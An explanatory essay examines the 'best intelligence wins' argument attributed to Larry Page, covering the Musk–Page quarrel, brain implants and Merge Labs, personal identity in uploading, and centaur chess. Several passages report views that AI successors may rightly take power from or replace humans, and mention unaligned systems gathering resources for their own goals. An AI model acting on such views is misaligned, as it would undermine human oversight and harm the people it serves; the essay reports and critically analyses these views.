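# Will Advanced AI Merge With Humans or Compete With Them? The "Best Intelligence Wins" Argument

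## The argument, where it comes from and the four claims it makes

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about what will happen to humans if machines become more intelligent than they are. Some expect people and machines to merge into one kind of being. Others expect them to compete for power and wealth, and humans might lose. A smaller group expects some of both and welcomes it. A well-known version of this view comes from Larry Page, who co-founded Google. According to a later New York Times report, Page told Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that humans would merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and that the best would win. His argument combines forecasts about technology, an idea from evolutionary biology and a moral judgement, and a person can accept some of these and reject others.

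### The quarrel and the people who reported it

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), first published in the Times that December, gives the fullest account. In July 2015, at a party in California's Napa Valley for Musk's 44th birthday, Musk and Page, friends for more than a decade, argued about whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it. Page described a digital utopia in which humans would eventually merge with the machines and there would one day be "many kinds of intelligence competing for resources". Musk answered that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page insisted that people should pursue the utopia, and he called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

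The exact wording is not very reliable, because the sentences about merging and competing are the reporters' paraphrase, published eight years after the party. Of the more than 80 people the reporters spoke to for the article, two had attended the party, and neither is named. The paraphrase has since begun to be treated as a quotation. For example, the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of Page's view, puts the line about the best winning in quotation marks when describing what Page imagines (Torres (2026), *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, which is mostly about Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI). There appears to be no public first-hand statement of the argument by Page, and none of the accounts discussed here includes a comment from him on the quarrel.

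Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), tells a similar story with a different date in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. He writes that Musk and Page had a passionate debate at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Musk argued that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this sentimental and asked why a machine's consciousness, if it could have one, would not be just as valuable. He accused Musk of bias towards his own species, and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human.

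The two dates fall on either side of Google's purchase of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. Isaacson places the quarrel before the purchase and presents it as one reason Musk tried to stop the deal. Perhaps one date is wrong, or the two men may well have had the same argument more than once, since Isaacson describes Musk raising the dangers of AI almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house.

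Musk has since given his own version under oath. On 28 April 2026 he testified in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he dated the decisive conversation to 2015 and said OpenAI existed because Page had called him that name. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Musk testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". This is the harshest remark anyone attributes to Page. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* quotes Musk's verdict on it as "This is nuts". Reporters in the courtroom noticed that Musk, otherwise monotone, became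 most animated when he recounted these talks.

Musk's testimony carries some weight because he gave it under oath, but he was hardly a neutral witness. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and his case rested on the idea that he had founded OpenAI as a safe counterweight to Google. He had also told the story before. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* calls it "oft-told", and *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) records that he told a television interviewer in April 2023 that Page wanted digital superintelligence as soon as possible. Musk also had a personal grievance, testifying that Page never spoke to him again after Musk hired the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google. The verdict does not settle what was said in the conversation, because the jurors found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the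 merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

Another version comes from *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In it, Page welcomes digital life as a "natural and desirable next step" for the cosmos and is almost certain that the outcome will be good if nobody holds the digital minds back. A Wall Street Journal essay adds the phrase "let the best minds win" to its summary of the passage, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. The essay was published after both the book and the Times article, so the phrase may echo the article.

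In all of these accounts, Page objects to a preference for humans or welcomes digital successors. Merger and the competition for resources appear only in the Times paraphrase and in texts that repeat it. It is therefore uncertain whether Page would endorse the complete argument, but the argument deserves attention whoever holds it.

### The four claims

Taken apart, the argument consists of these claims:

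1. Humans will merge with AI.
2. Many kinds of intelligence will compete for resources.
3. The best will win.
4. This outcome is good, and preferring humans is a prejudice.

The first two claims are forecasts that evidence could in principle confirm or refute. The third is worded as a forecast, but "best" usually expresses approval, and much of the argument's appeal comes from that word. The fourth is a moral claim, and without it nothing follows about what anyone should do. A person could believe the first three and conclude that humanity should do everything possible to prevent such a contest.

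Musk's position is close to that. When he replies that the machines would destroy humanity, he predicts that humans would lose and assumes that their loss would be a catastrophe. In the Times account, Page does not concede the prediction, since he describes a utopia that includes humans. In Isaacson's account, he hardly disputes the prediction and instead attacks the assumption. These are separate disagreements, because showing that humans would survive the contest would not settle whether their survival matters, or vice versa.

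Musk and Page agreed more on the first two claims than their quarrel suggests. Musk wants a merger too. He founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, and Roytburg reports that he told the court its goal was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis". According to Isaacson, when Musk and Altman planned OpenAI over dinner, they discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by large corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many competing systems would be safer because the systems would check and balance one another. So Musk also expected many kinds of intelligence to compete, but he wanted the competition to protect humans. Page, if the accounts are right, did not think humans needed special protection.

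### Merger and competition at the same time

People often present merger as the way to avoid a conflict with machines. In a 2017 blog post that Torres quotes, for example, Altman wrote that humans can either serve as the starter program for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out "what a successful merge looks like". By merging he has meant things as different as close friendship with a chatbot and uploading a brain to a computer.

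The argument that the Times attributes to Page does not treat merging and competing as alternatives, and they need not be. People who merge with machines could still be rivals. Two trading firms whose staff all think with the help of AI would still want the same customers, and two armies in the same condition would still want the same territory. Merged beings could also compete with AI systems that have no human part, or with people who had declined to merge or could not afford it. In Torres's account, Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whom Page recruited to Google in 2012, holds that those who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Torres asks who would get the chance to merge at all, given that a few companies would own the computers.

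How far Musk's reply applies depends on how one reads the paraphrase. It may mean that everyone merges first, and that the "many kinds of intelligence" are all varieties of human-machine combination. In that case his reply applies only in part, because no separate humanity would be left for separate machines to destroy, though one could still ask how much of the human part would remain in the winners. Or it may mean that merged humans compete with both unmerged humans and pure machines. Then his reply applies in full, and merging protects only those who do it, and only if the combination can compete successfully.

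### Natural selection, fitness, resources and alignment

Discussions of these claims often use four technical terms. The first, *natural selection*, is the process in which heritable variants that leave more copies become more common. It requires that individuals vary, that they inherit some of the differences, and that those differences affect how many copies each variant leaves. Even a small advantage is enough. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand carries a mutation that lets it leave 1 per cent more descendants per generation than the others. The ratio of mutants to the rest then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, and mutants make up half the population after about 694 generations, or about two weeks if the bacteria divide every half hour. Nobody has to plan or want the result. Whether AI systems vary, inherit and multiply in the way that selection requires is a separate question.

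*Fitness* is the rate at which a variant leaves copies of itself in a given environment. In a dark cave, a blind fish can be fitter than a sighted one, because eyes take energy to grow and there is nothing to see. If the cave is lit, the sighted fish may be fitter. The term describes only the rate of copying and implies no praise.

*Resources* are what an agent needs to run and multiply, such as energy, land, materials, computing power and money. Agents compete when they need the same resource and there isn't enough for all of them. Humans and AI systems are physically different, but their needs overlap. Altman once answered complaints about the energy used to train AI models by pointing out that a human also needs about twenty years of food before becoming smart. Torres objects that this comparison reduces people to a biological form of AI. Even if that objection is right, the comparison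 shows where competition could come from, since the same land can grow food or hold solar panels for a data centre.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system does what the humans concerned intend or what is in their interest. These can differ, as when a gambler intends the system to place one more bet but refusing would serve his interest. Alignment affects who the competitors in the second claim are. If AI systems are well aligned with the people who direct them, a contest between systems is in effect a contest between people or companies, and some humans win it. If they are not, the systems may gather resources for their own goals. Isaacson reports that Musk wanted AI to be an extension of the will of individuals, so that systems could not go rogue and develop their own goals. The Page portrayed in *Life 3.0* wants digital minds to be free and does not consider it a defect for a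 system to have its own goals.

### Three meanings of "best"

In the third claim, "best" might mean the most intelligent, the fittest or the most valuable.

If "best" means the fittest, the claim is true almost by definition, because given enough time the variants that leave more copies become more common, and calling them the best adds nothing. If it means the most intelligent, the claim is a real prediction and might be false. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, has no intelligence but can infect millions of computers, while a program that plays chess better than any human is copied only when somebody installs it. Among commercial AI models, a cheap and mediocre one may run in far more copies than an expensive and brilliant one. If "best" means the most valuable, the claim becomes a very bold theory of history in which the more worthy side prevails. Smallpox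 counts against that theory, since the virus spread through human populations for centuries and nobody took this as a sign of merit.

The argument works only if the cleverest, the fittest and the most valuable intelligence are the same one. Because the competitors are "kinds of intelligence", readers naturally picture the cleverest one ahead. But it will win only if it is also the fittest, and its victory is worth celebrating only if it is also the most valuable. Anyone who moves between these senses of "best" without comment is assuming both links.

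A defender can reply that the links need only hold as tendencies. Intelligence is a large part of why humans and not chimpanzees run the planet, and a more intelligent system would probably be better at finding energy, making money and avoiding threats. This is a reasonable case for the first link, though it shows only that intelligence helps, not that it always decides the outcome. In Isaacson's account, Page defends the second link with an argument that does not depend on winning, which is that machine consciousness, if it existed, would be as valuable as human consciousness. But even if a machine's mind counts for as much as a person's, the person's death is still a loss, and the machine's existence does not cancel it. Anyone who calls the replacement of humans good must also claim that the successors would be better or more numerous, or that the humans would lose nothing.

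Some people in AI do add a claim like this. The writer David A. Price, whose Wall Street Journal essay is the subject of Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, calls them "cheerful apocalyptics" and sees in their thinking a version of the maxim that might makes right. That criticism fits one remark he reports from Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher. Sutton asked why a machine that had become smarter than humans, and so could hold more power than they do, should not hold it, which moves directly from intelligence to power to the right to that power. The criticism fits less well when Sutton tells Price that it might be acceptable for humans to go if they were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That condition concerns the value of the outcome, and the machines' winning would not be enough to meet it. Anyone who defends the fourth claim in this second way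 needs a way to judge the winner that does not count the victory as evidence.

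## What "merging with AI" could mean

The claim that humans will merge with AI is hard to judge without knowing what would merge with what. In the broad sense, a merger is any arrangement in which human and machine thinking become parts of one working system, from a student writing essays with a chatbot to a person whose whole mind runs on a server. Biologists use the word more strictly, for lineages that come to reproduce as one unit. People who predict a merger often switch between these meanings, so it helps to separate them before looking at the predictions.

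### Reliance, implants, replacement and uploading

*Reliance* is the loosest arrangement. A person and an outside system divide the thinking and exchange information through the person's eyes, ears and fingers. A driver who follows a navigation app without knowing the route relies on it, as does a programmer who lets an AI model write most of the code. People already rely on such systems on a huge scale. The person can in principle stop, but a company usually owns the system and sets its goals.

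*Implants* connect the brain directly to a computer and leave the brain intact. Some use sensors to pick up some of the brain's signals, which software turns into commands. These exist only in small trials. Others send signals in the opposite direction, such as cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve and have been on the market for decades. With an implant that reads from the brain, the user decides what to attempt, but the manufacturer controls the software that interprets the attempt. Removing the device requires surgery.

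*Gradual replacement* would go further. Surgeons or tiny machines would swap brain tissue, piece by piece, for artificial parts that do the same job, until little or none of the original remained. Nobody can do this today. The person would be as independent as before if the parts worked on their own, as neurons do, but if the parts needed regular updates, the company that supplied the updates would have some control over the person's thinking.

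*Uploading* means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of the mind on a computer. This joins a human mind to computer hardware, not to an AI, though AI systems could presumably connect to an uploaded mind more easily than to a brain. Whoever ran the computer could pause, copy or edit the mind. Nobody has uploaded a human. In 2024 neuroscientists in the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how each connection behaves when the brain is working.

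### What Kurzweil, Altman and Musk expect

Ray Kurzweil makes the most ambitious predictions, with the most exact dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that 2045 would bring the singularity, his name for a change so fast and deep that it transforms human life beyond recognition. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025) summarises the two books as predicting a merger by 2045 in which intelligence expands "a millionfold". Kurzweil expects nanobots, robots small enough to enter the brain through its blood vessels, to connect the brain's outer layers to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. Because the computers would keep improving and the neurons would not, most of a person's thinking would soon happen in the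 cloud.

Kurzweil argues from long trends, above all the steady, decades-long fall in the price of computing. That trend is decent support for his forecast about machines. Robots that travel through the brain have no similar record, so his date for the merger rests on much weaker evidence than his date for the AI.

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley about when a merger would happen fell between 2025 and 2075. He gave no date of his own, but he thought the process had already begun. He wrote that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He expected the change to be gradual and hard to notice, and according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he still believed years later that "the merge happens slowly". He wants a merger because he thinks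 two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and he would rather have everyone on one team whose members care about each other. He calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario".

The software developer Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that the merger had not started and that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring humans along. Altman's examples support Hudson. In the essay, Altman admits that he has a very hard time resisting the algorithms and that he was becoming addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to fight it. He and his feed formed one working system in a sense, but hardly a team whose members cared about each other. If reliance counts as merging, then humans have already merged with AI, but this gives no reason to expect the conflict to go away.

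Musk's case is about communication speed. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published as *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in it. This somewhat understates human output, since a word carries more than one bit of information, but his general point holds because an AI could communicate at trillions of bits per second. He said that even a kindly AI would find talking to people "like talking to a tree". Neuralink therefore aims to reach the symbiosis he later spoke of in court by increasing the rate at which people and machines can communicate.

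He also told Fridman that people are already cyborgs. He said the limbic system, which he calls the primitive part of the brain, supplies the wants, and the much smarter cortex spends most of its effort satisfying them. Phones and computers add another layer that serves the same wants. Musk suggested that in a benign future, AI would be one more clever layer that keeps the limbic system happy, and humans would be its source of will. The comparison is a bit shaky because an AI would not depend on its human for survival, as a person's cortex and limbic system depend on each other.

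In a September 2026 television interview, Musk put peak human output at about 100 bits per second and said that any technology that raises it will improve the alignment of humans and machines, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business news report. This is plausible for a system that tries to help but misunderstands its instructions, because people could tell it more. But a system with its own goals would not drop them because it understood its user better, and a channel that also ran into the brain would give it a more direct way to influence the user. More bandwidth would also help only if people could think fast enough to use it.

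### Brain implants in late 2026

Neuralink's brain implant is the best known. According to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*, it has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When the user imagines moving a hand, the electrodes record the activity of nearby neurons, and software uses it to move a cursor. *The Merge*, a Life magazine story by Ashlee Vance, describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016 and received his implant on 28 January 2024.

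Only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted interface in clinical trials by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). That count includes patients of Neuralink's rivals Synchron, Paradromics and Precision Neuroscience. Neuralink had 21 participants in January and more than 30 by late November. In November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that companies use to apply for permission to sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the permission covers only the trial, that the implant remains experimental, and that Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or for how long. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the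 nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible.

Researchers measure the speed of these devices in bits per second. Ten bits per second is roughly the rate of someone who picks the right target out of 1,024 equally likely ones every second. A person with healthy hands manages 8 to 10 with a mouse. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own publications, reports that several participants have reached that range and that one passed 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers. In a 2017 Stanford study, three patients reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. The best rate has not quite tripled in nine years, although the tests may not be perfectly comparable.

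*Think Fast*, from Neuralink's competitor Paradromics, claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's device, over 20 times Neuralink's early results. No patient has produced that figure. It comes from a benchmark the company designed, and Paradromics (2025) presented the results on a conference poster before beginning its clinical study. Still, the result suggests that the electrodes are not the only limit on what a paralysed person can do with a cursor, which may depend as much on how fast anyone can choose where to move it.

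So far the implants restore abilities lost to illness or injury. Participants have used them to control phones and computers, play video games and steer a robotic arm. Neuralink's speech trial aims to turn intended words into text or a synthetic voice, with a target of 140 words a minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The closest thing to a direct link between a brain and an AI also comes from that trial. Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that one participant used the implant to phone his wife and to give commands to Grok, the AI system from Musk's company xAI, which then carried out tasks on a computer. Neuralink had tested these prototypes on one person and published no figures for their speed or accuracy. The implant is a great gain for him, but people who can speak can already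 give Grok commands without one.

The risks are another reason healthy people do not have implants. After Arbaugh's operation, some threads pulled back from his brain tissue. Neuralink changed its method and reported better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants. It says it has recorded no serious harm caused by the device, but implanting it still requires opening the skull. Will Biederman told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head. His company, Bridge Neurotech, is building a wearable device.

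### Merge Labs

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to avoid the surgery. OpenAI, an investor, gives the company's mission in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and says that Altman takes part in a personal capacity. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, based on interviews with the other founders, reports a first funding round of $252 million and describes the company's plan.

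Electrodes record only from the neurons next to them and reach a few millimetres into the brain. Ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of tissue and show details of about a tenth of a millimetre. Merge Labs would also use proteins, probably delivered into the brain by gene therapy, that attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. On its hiring page, the company describes this as connecting with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might sit outside the head.

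The proteins matter because ordinary ultrasound detects neurons firing only indirectly, through the extra blood that flows to them afterwards. In the review *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, Zhang (2026) puts this delay at one to two seconds, which is far too slow for conversation. Zhang also finds that the safety of long-term exposure is unclear and that systems which both read and influence the brain are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Proteins that signalled a cell's activity directly might shorten the delay. But Core Memory points out that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Merge Labs will start with medical trials, and its co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take "many years".

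### Will AI get there first?

Merging can keep humans from falling behind only if it happens in time. The timing objection is that AI systems might far surpass humans while implants can still only restore lost functions. People would then have no useful way to merge, or no say in the matter.

The advocates' own statements suggest that AI would match humans well before the two could merge. Kurzweil expects AI to equal humans in 2029 and the merger to be complete in 2045, sixteen years later. The nanobots he predicts for the 2030s would shorten that gap if they work. Musk told Fridman that one might consider implants for healthy people once thousands had used them for years at minimal risk, and his company has implanted about thirty. In the same interview, he hoped the data rate might rise from 10 bits per second to a megabit per second by about 2029, a 100,000-fold increase. He does plan to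 give patients more than normal abilities from the start, and IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026) reports that he promised an implant with three times the capability within the year. Even if it arrived on time, a threefold gain would be a very small part of the increase he hoped for.

The best answer is that AI would speed up the work. OpenAI expects AI to accelerate bioengineering, neuroscience and device design, and to infer what a person intends from weak and noisy signals. A better decoder would get more information from the same electrodes without another operation. AI systems capable enough to overtake people should also be able to solve problems that have held neurotechnology back for decades, and the gap might then close quickly.

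This answer is somewhat persuasive, but OpenAI has invested in the company, and AI would speed up some steps more than others. It could shorten the design of a protein or a chip more easily than the study that checks whether the protein is harmless after five years, because that study takes five years. Patients must also volunteer, surgeons must operate, and regulators must be convinced. An advanced AI might predict side effects so well that regulators accepted shorter trials, but they would first have to learn to trust its predictions.

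This answer also implies that AI capable of transforming neuroscience would come before merging. Unless AI development were slowed, people would therefore depend for some time on very capable systems they had not merged with. If those systems were willing to help, humans would already have solved the problem merging was supposed to solve, at least for that period. If they were unwilling, no merger would follow. Hudson makes a similar complaint about Altman's essay. Merging could still be worthwhile, for instance to keep people involved over the long run, but it cannot be what makes the first very capable systems safe.

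### Would the person survive?

Suppose the technology arrives in time. The philosopher Susan Schneider asks in *Artificial You* (2019) whether the being that came out of a merger would be the same person who went in. A close resemblance would not settle this. Identical twins may be alike in every way that matters to their friends, but they are still two people, and one can die while the other lives.

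Many advocates of merging hold some version of the *psychological-continuity* view, which says that a person is a pattern of memories, beliefs, habits and intentions. The person survives as long as each stage of the pattern grows out of the one before, whatever the pattern runs on. Kurzweil sees himself as a pattern that persists while the matter carrying it changes. The main rival is the *brain-based* view, which says that a person survives only if enough of the living brain does.

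Uploading is the hardest case for the view that a person survives if their pattern continues. Suppose a clinic scans a woman called Anna without hurting her and starts the copy on its computers. The copy remembers Anna's childhood and insists that it is Anna. Meanwhile, Anna gets up and goes to lunch. They can't both be Anna, because one person can't be eating and not eating at the same time. Yet both continue her pattern, so continuing the pattern is not enough to make the copy Anna. If the scan had killed her, the copy would be exactly the same, and it would be odd if her death turned it into Anna.

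Defenders can add a condition that psychological continuity preserves a person only when there is a single successor. This avoids the contradiction, but it has the odd result that whether the copy is Anna depends on what happened to somebody else. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that identity fails when a person divides, but argued that identity is not what we should care about. He thought what matters is that someone is psychologically continuous with us, and that having two such successors is no worse than having one. If he is right, Anna need not fear a scan that kills her. Most people would probably still refuse the scan, though Parfit would say their reluctance comes from a false belief about what they are.

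Gradual replacement looks much safer. Suppose that machines replaced Anna's 86 billion neurons over ten years, or about 270 every second. She would carry on with her life and never notice a break. Losing one neuron doesn't end a person, so no single step seems to kill her, yet at the end none of her original brain is left. She has survived on the psychological-continuity view but not on the brain-based view, although there may be no exact moment at which she died, just as there is no exact grain whose removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap. Schneider considers a middle position, in which the pattern must follow an unbroken path through space and time. On this view, Anna would not survive as the copy on the clinic's computers, but she might survive slow replacement.

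Someone could keep Anna's old neurons as the machines removed them and put them back together, alive, in their original order. There would then again be two candidates for being Anna, one with her body and unbroken daily life and the other with all of her original brain. Kurzweil similarly observed in his 2005 book that gradual replacement has the same result as making a copy and destroying the original. So the slowness may only make the loss harder to notice. A defender can answer that the slow process keeps every stage causally connected to the one before, as ordinary life does. But ordinary life replaces the molecules in neurons and mostly leaves the neurons in place.

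Another question is whether artificial parts would support consciousness at all. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that they would if they did exactly what the neurons did. Anna's behaviour would then stay the same, so if her experience were fading, she would still sincerely say it was as vivid as ever, and she would be wrong without any fault in her reasoning. Chalmers finds this very implausible. But his argument applies only to parts that work exactly like the ones they replace, and people want to merge with AI to think differently and faster. Parts that made this possible would also change the pattern on which the psychological-continuity view relies.

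Relying on a chatbot or steering a cursor with an implant raises no doubt about whether the person survives, because the brain stays largely as it was. That doubt grows as more of a person's thinking moves out of the brain, and people would have to move more of it out to keep up with far more capable machines. Kurzweil's millionfold expansion would therefore require the kind of merger in which the person's survival is most doubtful.

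## Whether competition would keep the human part of a merged system

Even if merging works, merged systems would have to compete with AI systems that have no human part. According to the *bottleneck objection*, a merged system would keep its human part only as long as the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The person has to be paid and makes mistakes, and above all, the rest of the system has to wait while the person reads, thinks and answers. Once a machine could do the person's share equally well, a company that kept the person would be slower and have higher costs than a rival that used the machine.

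How a merged system would lose its human part depends on the kind of merger. A firm whose staff work with chatbots would employ fewer people. A person with a brain implant would remain part of the system, but the implant could answer more and more questions without input from her neurons, leaving her to do less and less of the thinking. People who allowed this might outperform people who insisted on thinking everything through.

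### How much a slow step costs

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. In the usual statement of Amdahl's law, if a share *s* of the work stays at the old speed and the rest runs *k* times faster, the whole job runs 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times faster.

Suppose a job used to take humans 100 hours, and a human must still do ten of them. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster, that part takes 54 minutes and the whole job takes 10.9 hours. This is about 9 times faster than before, but a rival that uses AI for the whole job finishes in one hour. The merged system's machines spend 92 per cent of the time waiting for the human. If a human must do only one hour in 100, the job takes just under two hours, which is about 50 times faster than before but still half the rival's speed. Faster machines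 widen the gap. If AI worked 1,000 times faster than humans, the rival would finish in six minutes, while the job with ten human hours would still take just over ten hours.

The law assumes that the machines have nothing else to do while they wait for a person. An insurer with thousands of separate claims could give them other claims and hire more people to check the results, so its total output would hold up even though each claim moved slowly. This doesn't work when each step depends on what an opponent has just done, as in financial trading or defence against a cyberattack. In other kinds of work, speed of thought hardly matters because something else sets the pace. Wheat ripens at the same rate whether or not a person is involved in planning the farm's work. In such cases, the bottleneck objection can rest only on the person's pay and mistakes.

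Software companies already have this problem. When AI writes the code, human review becomes the slow step, and the developer Armin Ronacher describes two responses. A project can limit how much code comes in, or it can let machines review machine-written code. Victoria University of Wellington's *Like drinking from a firehose* (2026) describes similar pressure in other firms, where managers now expect work that once took days or weeks to take hours. A senior manager at a multinational told the researchers that his company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. These are anecdotes, but they show how competition could work against the human reviewer. Limiting the flow of code keeps the reviewer in control, but a company that does this can stay competitive only if its rivals do the same or its code is noticeably better as a result.

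### Ten bits a second

Musk hopes that implants will remove the delay by letting people communicate faster. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give a reason for doubt in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, where they estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. A fast typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that a reader who has seen the first half of a word can often guess the rest, so each character carries only about one bit and the typist produces roughly 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder or twitching between keystrokes doesn't change the text, so it doesn't count. Zheng and Meister find rates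 of the same order for movement, perception and memory.

An implant would raise the human rate of about 10 bits per second if slow fingers were the cause, but one of Zheng and Meister's examples suggests that they are not. In blindfolded contests, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it from memory. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion memorised it in about five and a half seconds, or about 12 bits per second, and his hands played no part in that stage. Zheng and Meister therefore suggest, half in jest, that typing through a very advanced Neuralink device might one day be about as fast as making a phone call. Neuralink's best patients already come close to 10 bits per second with a cursor.

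The estimate covers tasks whose possible outcomes the researchers can list. Nobody knows how to count the bits in a half-formed plan, and if the brain holds much more than a person can express, a good enough implant might pick up some of it. A few bits can also matter a great deal, since approving a plan takes just one. But approving it wisely requires understanding it, and a plan of 30,000 words takes two hours to read at 250 words a minute. An implant that delivered the words faster would save time only if the person could also understand them faster.

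Uploading might be an exception. If a computer could run a copy of a person's mind 100 times faster than a brain does, the copy would read the plan in just over a minute and would no longer be the bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes. But it would still have to compete with AI systems designed for the job, and the doubts about whether the person had survived would remain.

### Human-computer teams in chess

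Chess is the best test so far of what competition does to mixed teams, because it has had strong machines for longer than almost any other field and its games have clear results. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov proposed that humans and machines play as partners. Kasparov (2010) wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was to reach the highest level of chess ever played. Top players tried this in León, Spain, from 1998. Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments let anyone enter with any mixture of people and programs. Players called the mixed teams centaurs.

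Two American amateurs running three computers at once won the first of these tournaments, ahead of grandmasters with better machines. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. But the next title went to a team from the United Arab Emirates that ran the powerful Hydra machine and held off a German centaur team in the last round, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

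*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Ken Regan, compares the quality of moves played by freestyle teams and by computers alone. Regan used a later program, Stockfish 4, to analyse 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. When he ranked the performances by how often the players chose Stockfish's preferred move, freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by average size of error, the teams did slightly worse than the computers. So human-computer teams were probably better than computers alone in those years, but by less than Kasparov's account suggests.

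By 2014 centaurs' lead over engines (chess programs) playing alone was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, by the tournament's director, Nickel (2014), reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds the centaurs among the 30 entrants had scored 53.5 points against the engines' 42.5. The centaurs won 24 of those 96 games, lost 13 and drew the rest. Twenty of the wins came with the white pieces, which move first, and Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in preparing openings. One private engine on very strong hardware had an even score against them. The humans also did some harm by losing time and making operating errors. One missed a winning attack because he relied too much on his engines' evaluation of the game as level.

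In a similar event in 2017, two entries playing as engines led with 11.5 points from 20 games, and the best centaurs had 11. These figures come from *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* by Ozymandias, a participant who had corrected some results himself. Half a point means little when about nine games in ten end in draws, but the centaurs no longer had a visible advantage.

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines, so human slowness matters less. Even there, the human contribution has almost disappeared. The Washington Times (2016) reported that players drew 87 per cent of the games in the 28th world championship final. The winner attributed success to feeding the computer more good ideas than one's opponent did. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he used to win this way, in one game by finding a rook move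 whose value the engines of the time could not detect. He thinks engines that use neural networks have made such victories very rare. He later won the 32nd championship with just two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws. According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, the other ten were won only because one player died, and ten players shared the title.

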